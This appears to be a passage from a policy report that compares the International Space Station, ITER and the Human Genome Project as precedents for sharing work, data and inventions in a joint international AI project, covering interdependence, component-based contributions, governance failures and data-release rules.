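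After the Shuttle retired in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz until SpaceX began flying them in 2020. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from roughly $20 million in the mid-2000s to about $90 million. NASA kept buying seats after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, while also paying American companies to build a replacement. This dependence kept the two countries working together, but it also gave the United States a strong incentive to end it.

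Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the partnership most severely. The head of Roscosmos hinted that without Russian engines the station might fall on the United States or Europe, and his successor said that Russia would leave after 2024, but it stayed. Also in 2022, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to swap seats, so that each country's spacecraft carries one of the other's crew members without payment. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* explains that at least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to operate the two linked segments. If one country's spacecraft had to stop flying, the swap would keep both nationalities aboard.

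ESA suspended its joint Mars mission with Russia within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, even though it depended heavily on Russia there too. The European rover was nearly ready but needed a Russian rocket and landing platform, and ESA accepted years of delay to replace them. The station differed in that people were living on it and nobody could safely take it apart. Interdependence seems to do most to keep partners together when a break would endanger something already running.

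Aoki concludes that political will decides whether a large project between countries that are not allies survives. The station fits that view less well than the cancelled Shuttle–Salyut flights do, because the United States gave up only a plan in 1982 but would have had to give up a working laboratory in 2022. But no Russian or American leader ever tried very hard to leave the station, so its history doesn't show what would happen if one did.

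Although the partners depend on each other, NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how serious an air leak is in a small chamber at the end of the Russian segment. The chamber has been leaking since 2019, and Kommersant's *МКС еще полетает* reports that the loss had reached about 900 grams a day by early June 2026. On 5 June, while two cosmonauts prepared repairs that risked further damage, NASA told the other five people aboard to shelter in a docked SpaceX capsule. Russia called off the repairs and applied more sealant. This contrasts with Ferrazzani and Farand's 2014 claim that the partners made decisions "without a trace of dispute". NASA could protect the crew but could not carry out the repair its own way, which shows how little authority the lead partner has inside another partner's module.

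In July Roscosmos agreed to operate the station through 2030, as the other partners had already done, but in late October its head said that the partners might bring the station down in 2031 or 2032 (Rutkovskaya, 2026, *МКС может быть затоплена в 2031-2032 годах*). NASA replied in November that 2030 was still its target but that it saw no technical obstacle to flying longer (*МКС могут использовать и после 2030 года*, 2026). But *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next* quotes the chair of NASA's safety advisers as saying that shrinking budgets have reduced the margin for managing risks "to an alarming level".

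The partners have no plan for a joint successor. NASA wants to rent space on stations owned by American companies, and it asked for bids in October, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). Some European, Japanese and Canadian firms belong to the consortia that may build them. Russia plans its own station and hopes to launch the first module in 2028. The July talks offered only technical standards that future Russian and American stations might share, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). So the partners have stayed in the existing project because they depend on each other, but they haven't chosen to become dependent on each other again.

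### China's separate station

China never joined the station. Any partner could have blocked its entry by refusing to renegotiate the agreement, and the United States opposed letting it in. Since 2011, American law has also barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government without special approval. Members of Congress who supported the ban feared that China would take American technology for its missiles. The Shuttle–Salyut plan had raised a similar concern.

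China launched the three modules of its Tiangong station in 2021 and 2022 and has kept crews aboard since 2022, according to *NASA Agrees with Industry, Keep CLD Program As Is*. China had approved a human spaceflight programme with a station as its final stage in 1992, before Russia joined the international station, so exclusion alone does not explain Tiangong. But the ban did not prevent a Chinese station, and it left NASA knowing less about the station and unable to influence it.

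Tiangong has since become a reason to keep the older station flying. A bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in March 2026 would extend operations to September 2032, partly so that the United States does not cede leadership in orbit to China before commercial stations are ready. The Americans once defended the station as a way to work with Russia, and it now has support as a way to compete with China. China belongs to ITER, the international fusion project, so its absence from the station reflects a political choice more than a general rule about big science.

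### What an AI project could copy

Nobody seems to have studied the station as a model for AI in as much detail as Forethought studied Intelsat. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues list it with CERN and ITER as inspiration for a "joint AI megaproject". They note that such projects are too expensive for some countries to build alone and that all three have included rivals, but they don't say how partners would divide the work.

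The economist Stephen Roach, in *From Russia With Love*, thinks the station lasted because its designers ensured that neither the United States nor Russia could run it alone, and because leaving became too costly. He wants the United States and China to create similar ties in AI and other fields, through joint laboratories, shared data sets and staff whose credentials both countries accept. He would begin with their 1979 science agreement, but the version they renewed at the end of 2024 excludes AI. Roach also presents American–Soviet cooperation as continuous from 1975, although it collapsed a few years later.

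A reader objected in a reply to his essay that the station was one bounded project, while AI is also an industry and a military capability. As a result, the reader argued, the United States increasingly treats any dependence on China for AI as a security risk. NASA's reaction to relying on Soyuz suggests how governments behave once they see dependence that way.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a partnership between rival powers like the one behind the station, though it doesn't mention the station itself. The two governments would merge a leading laboratory from each country and fund it well enough to stay ahead of all others. The merged lab would train one model, adapt it into American and Chinese versions, and split the computing power for running them roughly equally. Each country could then stop worrying that the other would be first to get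 AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

This design lacks the mutual dependence that held the station together. If Russia had left in 2022, it could not have taken the American power supply with it. A country that left the joint laboratory would keep a complete copy of the latest model, because the scheme is designed to give each country one, and would lose only its part in later models. That loss might be enough to keep it in as long as each new model required both countries' researchers. But once a model can do most AI research by itself, a departing country may need only its copy.

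Engineers could try to restore the dependence by splitting the model. A large model processes text through a long sequence of layers, so American computers could hold the first half and Chinese computers the second, and neither country could run it alone. The split model would be slow, because a model produces text one short piece at a time, and each piece has to pass through all the layers before the next can begin. If a signal takes a fifth of a second to cross the Pacific and return, one conversation could advance by at most five pieces a second, and an answer of a thousand pieces would take over three minutes. Many conversations could run at once, so this might be tolerable for slow research, but probably not for a commercial product. Either side could also use the model's answers to train a replacement for the half it lacks.

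The station's data rules also apply only partly to AI. Its partners can connect a module safely by knowing the dimensions of the docking port and the voltage of the cables, without learning how anyone built the engines. Similarly, a customer can use an AI model without seeing its weights. But judging whether a model is safe may require knowing how its developer trained it, which is what a rival would want to learn. The waiver of liability would also be less useful for AI, because it works between partners who have all chosen to accept the danger, and a faulty AI system would mostly harm outsiders.

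Other parts of an AI effort are easier to divide. The two countries could build a joint testing centre in which each kept its own model on its own guarded computers, under its own law, and the other sent in tests through an agreed connection. Neither would have to reveal its weights, and each could disconnect. The centre would copy the station's use of separate modules joined by agreed interfaces, but the countries would not need to depend on each other much. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country might secretly develop a better model and present an inferior one. Testers could not check for this the way astronauts can see what their partners have attached to the station.

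## ITER: shared construction of a fusion reactor

The United States, China and Russia are building ITER in southern France with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. ITER is meant to show that fusion can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber in which magnets keep hydrogen gas, at about 150 million degrees, away from the walls. Unlike the space station, whose partners joined separate modules and bartered under NASA's lead, ITER has no lead partner, and its members' parts have to fit together to within millimetres.

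### From Geneva to Cadarache

Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion reactor to Ronald Reagan when they met in Geneva in November 1985. European governments had refused to pool their fusion research in 1958, but by the 1980s the next machine looked too expensive for anyone to build alone. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and Euratom spent most of the following fifteen years on the design. The first full version cost too much. The United States left in the late 1990s, and the others had their engineers design a machine at about half the price. The United States returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed in 2005.

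By then the members were stuck on where to build the reactor. The European Union offered Cadarache, in Provence, with support from Russia and China. Japan offered Rokkasho, with support from the United States and South Korea. Ministers settled on France in June 2005, after a deadlock of about eighteen months. In return, Japan received a larger share of the staff posts than its contribution would have earned, some contracts at Europe's expense, and a jointly funded research programme at home. It also won the right to name the first director-general, and the partners later let it name the second, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The members had thus bargained away the choice of who would run the project to settle where to build it.

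The seven members signed the agreement in November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007, almost 22 years after the Geneva summit.

### Paying in components

Europe, as host, pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six members pay about 9% each. Once the machine is running, Europe's share will fall to 34%, while the United States and Japan will pay 13% each and the other four 10% each.

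ITER says that its members make nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than cash. Each member has a "domestic agency" that hires companies, usually at home, and delivers what they make.

The members gave each component a fixed value in an invented currency, the ITER Unit of Account. A member that delivers a magnet valued at 100 units gets credit for 100 units, whatever the magnet cost to make. This avoids arguments about wages and exchange rates, and each member absorbs its own overruns. But it means nobody has a reliable total in real money. In 2014, according to Physics Today, the US Department of Energy estimated that the US share of construction, 9.1%, would cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. If the other members' costs had been proportionate, construction would have cost between $43 billion and $71 billion in total. The usual estimate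 at the time was at least €16 billion.

Several members also make the same kind of part. Six countries manufactured the superconducting cable for the magnets, according to Science (2014). Using one or two suppliers would have been cheaper, but then most members would have paid for a reactor without learning how to build one. The members expect fusion to become an industry and want their own companies to be ready for it.

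The drawback is that the machine needs every part. The Manhattan Project paid for several routes to a bomb so that one success would be enough, whereas one late supplier can delay ITER's assembly. If each of seven members had a 90% chance of delivering on time, and delays were independent, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 48%.

### One chamber from two sets of factories

Europe and South Korea, for example, are each making parts of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. It will weigh about 5,200 tonnes and consists of nine sectors, shaped like the segments of an orange. Europe was originally going to make seven sectors and South Korea two, but South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016 (World Nuclear News, *Europe completes manufacture of second ITER vessel sector*).

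Korea used one shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, while Europe used a consortium of three firms in Italy. They used different manufacturing techniques and allowed different margins of error, and each had to build its own mock-ups to prove its methods. Because the vessel touches many other systems, any change to it forced changes elsewhere, which the central staff had to negotiate with members and their suppliers. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* describes an almost endless exchange that had already cost the central organisation tens of millions of euros.

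Korea delivered its four sectors between 2020 and late 2024. Europe's last sector reached the site in October 2026, sixteen years after work on the European sectors began. The head of Europe's domestic agency said his team had used what Korea learned in making its sectors, according to Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026). So the members passed on experience, though a single factory would have had it from the start.

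Before lowering each sector into the assembly pit, workers fit it with two magnets and a thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. In late 2021, tests found leaks in the shield's cooling pipes. Manufacturers had cleaned the panels with hydrochloric acid before plating them with silver, and chlorine trapped near the welds had slowly cracked the steel. According to ITER's *Key components to be repaired*, the way the designers had attached the pipes made it impossible to wash all the residue away.

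Welding had also distorted the edges of the first three vessel sectors, all Korean, so much that the automatic machines meant to join the sectors could not work properly. Engineers had lowered the first assembled module into the pit in May 2022, and at first hoped to repair its edges there. After finding signs of the same corrosion in other cooling pipes that September, they decided to lift the module out and take it apart, although they expected a delay of about three years, according to *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues.

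Some shield panels sent for repair sat in humid air at a port after a customs inspection and arrived covered in corrosion spots. Their silver coating was too thin, so the engineers removed it and polished the steel instead. They put the first repaired module into the pit in April 2025. Noh and colleagues conclude that factories should machine a sector's edges last, after the welding that distorts them. Europe's final sector was getting its last machining at the factory in August 2026, according to Fusion for Energy's *ITER's Vacuum Vessel comes together* (2026).

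### The 2013 review and the reforms

The ITER agreement requires an independent review of the project's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the team that wrote the third review. It was so harsh that the Council of member governments restricted who could read it. A leaked summary said the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

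The director-general was responsible for assembling the machine but had little power over those making it. According to Science, domestic agencies that disagreed with him sometimes went behind his back and pressured him through their governments' delegates to the Council. Nationality also influenced appointments, because the mix of staff had to reflect the members' contributions. Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013) reports that a separate Ernst & Young review found Europe's agency "was not fit for operation" when it became autonomous in 2007.

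Madia's team also criticised the Council for acting only on unanimous decisions. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity for the total budget, the director-general and the main management structure. On most other matters, members can hold a vote weighted by contribution if they cannot agree, but the delegates habitually required unanimity on these too, which gave every government a veto.

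The Council accepted all the recommendations in February 2014. In March 2015 it appointed Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, as director-general and endorsed his plan for reform. Bigot created a board that brought together the heads of the domestic agencies, and he obtained a reserve fund so that the central organisation could pay for design changes without first arguing over who owed what. He also produced the detailed schedule that the project had lacked.

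Discipline seems to have improved. Fusion Power Associates (2017) reports that the project met all the milestones the Council had set for 2016 and 2017. But the milestones measured how much the members had built and did not reliably indicate the quality of the work, since Korea was then making the sectors that later needed repair.

### How much of the delay came from governance

The dates and costs have changed as follows. The first cost is inferred from Science's statement that the estimate had tripled.

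| Plan | First operation | Full fusion fuel | Estimated construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | About €5 billion |
| Official position in early 2014 | 2020 | – | At least €16 billion |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more |

The move in ITER's start date from 2025 to 2034 exaggerates the latest delay, because the old plan began with a brief test in a partly finished machine and the new one begins with real experiments. The date for running on the full fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, slipped by four years.

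The starting date had already slipped nine years, from 2016 to 2025, before anyone found the leaks. Bad governance explains much of the delay, including slow design decisions and the long lack of a believable schedule. In June 2013 disputes over the design stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months. But some of the delay was unavoidable, since 2016 was probably never realistic for members who had to set up an organisation and finish the design at the same time.

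Most of the later delay came from the defects. Any country building its first reactor of this size could have made the same mistakes, and European sectors needed edge repairs too. Shared construction did not cause the cracks, but it made recovery harder because panels had to be shipped across the world for repair. French safety law also contributed to the delay. Nuclear News' *French regulator puts ITER tokamak welding on hold* (2022) reports that the nuclear regulator declined in February 2022 to clear the project for the next stage of assembly. Welding would therefore have been late even without the defects.

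JET, the shared European machine at Culham, is a rough comparison. Its members paid mostly in cash to a central team, which bought the parts and built the machine in about five years. JET was much smaller, and its members were close allies, but its record suggests that ITER's way of dividing the work delayed it by several years.

ITER's assembly is now ahead of its 2024 schedule, which already allowed for the repairs. In July 2026 workers lowered the sixth of nine modules into the pit almost half a year early, and they expect to install the last in mid-2027, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

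The ITER agreement may expire too soon. It lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the machine down. Experiments would therefore have to end in 2037, two years before the reactor is due to start using its full fuel. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by 2036, so each of the seven governments could demand something in return for its consent. Even the full extension would leave about thirteen years for experiments, although ITER has planned for twenty.

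### Sharing inventions among rivals

The agreement treats inventions differently depending on who made them and what others want to do with them:

| Kind of knowledge | Public fusion research by other members | Commercial fusion by other members |
|---|---|---|
| A member or its contractor invents something for ITER | Free licence | Licence on terms at least as good as any outsider gets |
| The central organisation invents something | Free licence | The same |
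| A contractor uses an older patent that the machine needs | Free licence | The owner must try to offer fair terms |
| A contractor uses an older trade secret | Free to the central organisation for building and repair; others may have to pay | The owner must try to offer fair terms |

A Korean shipbuilder can therefore own a welding method it develops for ITER, but it cannot refuse to license the method to a Chinese reactor company if China requests a licence on the usual terms. The licences continue even if a member leaves ITER.

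Rivals accepted this mainly because nobody expected to sell fusion power for decades, so a technology's owner lost almost no sales by licensing it free for research. Companies could also keep their older secrets from competitors. The agreement bans any non-peaceful use of what members receive through ITER. It does not require members to transfer technology in breach of their own export-control laws, which made it easier for the United States to sign alongside China and Russia.

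The arrangement has also survived the war in Ukraine. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia end in 2024, but Russia remains a full member of ITER and has continued to deliver parts, including a ring-shaped magnet of about 200 tonnes shipped in late 2022. ITER's agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Members other than the European host have been able to withdraw since 2017, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost.

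### Private fusion and faster markets

Private investors had put about $7 billion into fusion companies by late 2024, according to ITER. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which researchers from MIT founded in 2018, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company first hoped to run it by 2025, but in 2025 it was aiming for 2027. Even if SPARC is delayed again, the company may need only about ten years from its founding to first operation, whereas ITER will have taken 28 years from the signing of its agreement.

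The comparison makes the company look somewhat better than it should. Its magnets use a superconductor that was not available in quantity when ITER's designers chose theirs, and stronger magnets allow a smaller machine. The company also built on decades of public research and can choose suppliers without having to divide contracts among countries. It needs investors, so its dates deserve some doubt.

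Countries have become less keen to share as fusion has moved closer to the market. Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, but in 2023, after Brexit, it chose to spend the money on its own programme instead of rejoining. Companies are already trading parts of the technology. In April 2026 Commonwealth announced a partnership to supply magnets to Realta, another fusion company, according to Nuclear News. ITER, by contrast, has released its simulation software for anyone to use.

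An AI project that copied ITER's terms would face this reluctance to share from the start. If the central organisation trained a model, it would have to license the model to every member, and members could license it to their own companies. That might leave seven rival governments holding the same weights. A member that left would keep its copy, as in Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory. Advanced chips would be among the most valuable things the United States could contribute, but it could use the export-control exception to withhold them from China.

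Delay would also cost an AGI project more than it costs ITER. ITER's members lose no customers while they wait, whereas a leading AI company can earn billions of dollars in a quarter. The first partner's chips might be worn out or obsolete before the last partner's arrived. But an AGI project would be easier to share in one respect, because a data centre can start work before all its servers arrive, while a reactor can't run until every sector is in place.

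ITER's distinction between research and commercial use might still work for a narrower AI project. Members could jointly develop tests for dangerous abilities or tools for inspecting models, share them free with public researchers and license them to companies on equal terms. Companies would probably agree to this more readily than to sharing a frontier model, because they earn money from models and would lose few sales by sharing a safety test.

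## The Human Genome Project and its private rival

A private company may produce fusion power before ITER does. The Human Genome Project faced a similar rival. The project began in 1990, and its main task was to read the human genome, the sequence of about three billion chemical units, called bases, that make up human DNA. In 1998, a new company announced that it would finish this task sooner and for much less money.

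### Two main funders and twenty centres

The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) started the Human Genome Project in 1990, planning to spend about $200 million a year and finish by 2005. Researchers at 20 universities and research centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China eventually did the sequencing, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the National Human Genome Research Institute, the NIH institute that led the work. But the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

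People usually put the project's cost at $3 billion. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to about $3.7 billion from the American government alone between 1990 and 2003. Only a small part of that money went to sequencing the human genome. The rest paid for new technology, studies of disease, and work on mice, worms and other organisms.

Each funder paid its own scientists under its own rules, and no treaty bound the participants. The centres divided the genome among themselves. Japanese groups, for example, sequenced much of chromosomes 21 and 22. Each centre announced on a shared website which region it planned to sequence, so that others would not duplicate the work. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before, which kept slow laboratories from reserving large regions. Centres also agreed to exchange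 raw data and check one another's results for errors.

### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, 99% of which was still to be done. Biologists normally released data when they published a paper, and the American funders allowed them six months to release it. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had led the sequencing of a nematode worm, proposed releasing human data every day.

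The meeting adopted most of what they wanted. Large centres would automatically put any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases on their own websites, preferably daily, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. The threshold rose to 2,000 bases in 1997.

Scientists had several reasons to agree to daily release. It showed who was working on what and exposed centres that fell behind, which one American laboratory director called "punishment by public humiliation". It kept the big centres from exploiting the data before anyone else could see it. Companies had also been filing many applications to patent genes whose function nobody knew, and daily release made those patents harder to get because an inventor can't normally patent something already public.

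Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the meeting. He later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter, who ran a large sequencing institute, also objected to releasing unchecked data. The *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996), from HUGO, an international association of genome scientists, states that all participants endorsed the principles. Olson doubts that even a majority did. Those present voted as individuals because most could not commit their governments.

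The funders made this informal agreement nearly binding. The Wellcome Trust made rapid release a condition of its grants in 1996, and the NIH added a similar condition in April. American law let universities patent discoveries made with public money, so the NIH could only discourage patents on raw sequence and watch for them.

Germany had promised a group of drug companies three months' privileged access to data from its national programme. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome programme, and his counterpart at the Department of Energy warned the German research ministry that a programme with such restrictions was not really part of the Human Genome Project. The leader of the German sequencing also threatened to refuse his nearly DM20 million grant. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing centres from the arrangement. Japan received a milder warning that March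 and later let its scientists follow the principles under an unwritten agreement. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release of data.

This pressure worked because two funders paid for most of the project and scientists elsewhere wanted to belong to it. It was also somewhat unfair, because daily release harmed Germany and Japan more than it harmed the United States. American inventors had a year after publication to apply for a patent, while inventors in most other countries had no such period. Some centres did not fully comply and in 1997 were still releasing data only every three months.

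### Celera and the new timetable

Venter's new company, Celera, announced in May 1998 that it would sequence the human genome within three years. *The Human Genome Project*, published by the teaching-equipment supplier miniPCR, puts Celera's private funding at $300 million, roughly what the American government spent on the public project in 1998 alone.

The public project first mapped where large pieces of DNA belonged in the genome and then sequenced each piece. Celera skipped the mapping. It broke the whole genome into small fragments at random, sequenced them and used computers to order them by matching their overlaps. This saved time, but the genome contains many repeated passages, and a fragment from one of them could fit in several places, so critics expected gaps. Celera also added the public project's daily releases to its own data. The public scientists could not do the same with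 Celera's data, because Celera's terms barred redistribution.

Venter suggested that the public project sequence the mouse genome instead. In June 1998 a congressional committee held a hearing on whether the government still needed to fund the sequencing of the human genome. Collins told the committee that only the public project was committed to closing all the gaps in the sequence, and that Celera's owners could change their minds about releasing data. The public project's daily release of data, which had divided scientists two years earlier, became one of his main arguments for continuing the project.

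The project survived but changed its plans. Its leaders moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. They concentrated the work in five large centres and coordinated it by phone, often weekly. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding. The centres also adopted the same new sequencing machines as Celera, so the machines' maker, Celera's parent company, supplied both sides.

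On 26 June 2000 President Clinton celebrated the two drafts at the White House with Collins and Venter beside him. NHGRI's account of the event doesn't mention Celera. The public draft covered about 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. The two sides published their papers in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public centres continued until April 2003 and reduced the gaps to fewer than 400.

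People still disagree about how much Celera and the public project sped each other up. Williams (2010) writes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that many observers credit Celera with the public project's faster schedule. The public project's defenders can answer that Celera used the project's data, and that Sulston and Waterston already thought in 1995 that they could finish before 2005 by steadily improving existing methods.

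The draft and the new completion date both followed Celera's announcement, which supports the claim that Celera sped up the public project. But American spending on the project rose only 4% in 1999 and 14% in 2000, after rising 14% in 1998, so the acceleration probably owed more to the new plan, British money and better machines than to a surge in American funding. The machines would have helped the public project even without Celera.

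### What Celera's restrictions cost

From 2001 to 2003 Celera controlled the data on genes that it had sequenced but the public project had not. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, and universities $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the public project would release data on the same genes by 2003.

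Heidi Williams, an economist, used this period to measure how restrictions on data affect later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera had held 1,682 (6%). She compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project first sequenced in 2001, the year Celera released its draft.

| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
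| Some evidence linking the gene to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40.1% | 56.3% | 35% |
| Firm evidence of such a link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The simple comparison overstates the harm because the public project deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. The last column adjusts for this using the number of papers on each gene before 2001, and gives the loss as a share of the average for all genes. Williams summarises the effect as a reduction of 20 to 30 percent.

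She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the other 635, which it released in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it would be in. Scientists still knew less about the second group in 2008. Her results are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing the loss of a year of research that nobody later made up.

The losses are surprising given that academics had free access. Williams found that some academics were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Companies worried about negotiating a licence because it meant revealing their ideas to Celera, which also developed products.

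Williams's study can't show whether Celera did more harm than good, because it leaves out any benefit from faster sequencing. Restricting 6% of genes for two years, if it stopped all progress on them, would be roughly equivalent to delaying research on the whole genome by six weeks. If Celera brought the public data forward by more than that on average, science may have gained overall. This estimate treats all genes as equally valuable, and nobody knows exactly how much time Celera saved.

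Some researchers may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, in which case total research fell by less than one would infer from her figures. Her result also concerns Celera's contracts, not patents. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later research or investment. One possible reason is that a patent makes the sequence public, while Celera restricted access to the data.

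### Money for ethics

The project's American funders set aside 3% of their budgets, later 5% at the NIH, to study its ethical, legal and social implications. This came to between $110 million and $190 million over the whole project. Researchers used the money to study, among other things, genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers and employers.

Critics complained that the project's ethics budget produced a great deal of scholarship but had little influence on decisions. The decision at the Bermuda meeting to release all sequence data daily supports their complaint, because it affected patents, companies and patients but was made mostly by sequencers, computing experts and funding officials. The United States passed a law against genetic discrimination only in 2008, five years after the project ended. The ethics research may have helped to prepare that law, but the funding gave the researchers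 no power to delay or change the sequencing. For ethicists to have more influence on an AGI project, they would need a formal role in its decisions, such as a vote on whether to train or release a model.

### Release and rivalry in AI

Genome data became more valuable as more people used them, and publishing them did little direct harm. But publishing model weights can spread dangerous abilities, so a public AI project could follow the Bermuda Principles for safety tests and scientific data, but not for its most dangerous models.

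An AGI project could still use daily release internally. Much of the Bermuda rule's value came from letting centres see one another's progress and mistakes. Members of an AGI project could report training runs, failed safety tests and security incidents to one another every day without publishing the weights. They might be less candid than the genome scientists, because these reports could reveal commercially valuable methods.

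The funders' power would be harder to reproduce. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could set rules because most of the scientists depended on their grants. Leading AI companies don't need public grants, so a government would have to influence them by regulating them or buying from them.

The competition with Celera is also a poor guide to how a public AI project would fare against private companies. The Human Genome Project had more money than Celera and an eight-year start, whereas a public AI project would start late against companies with far more money.

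Sequencing the genome was also a finite task. Once the public project had sequenced a gene, Celera could no longer charge much for it. But by the time a public laboratory matched today's best AI model, companies would probably have built a better one.

Rivalry is also more dangerous in AI than in genomics. The public genome project responded to Celera by publishing a draft full of gaps, which it could safely fill later. An AI developer that skips safety tests to save time may not be able to undo any damage that results. Governments shouldn't count on a public competitor to improve the industry if it would mainly make everyone hurry.

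Williams also suggests that a public body could pay the company to release its data, which would keep the benefits of private work without the restrictions. With Celera, this would have meant buying out at most two years of control over 1,682 genes. Buying the rights to a frontier model would cost far more, but governments could buy AI companies' safety tools and let everyone use them.
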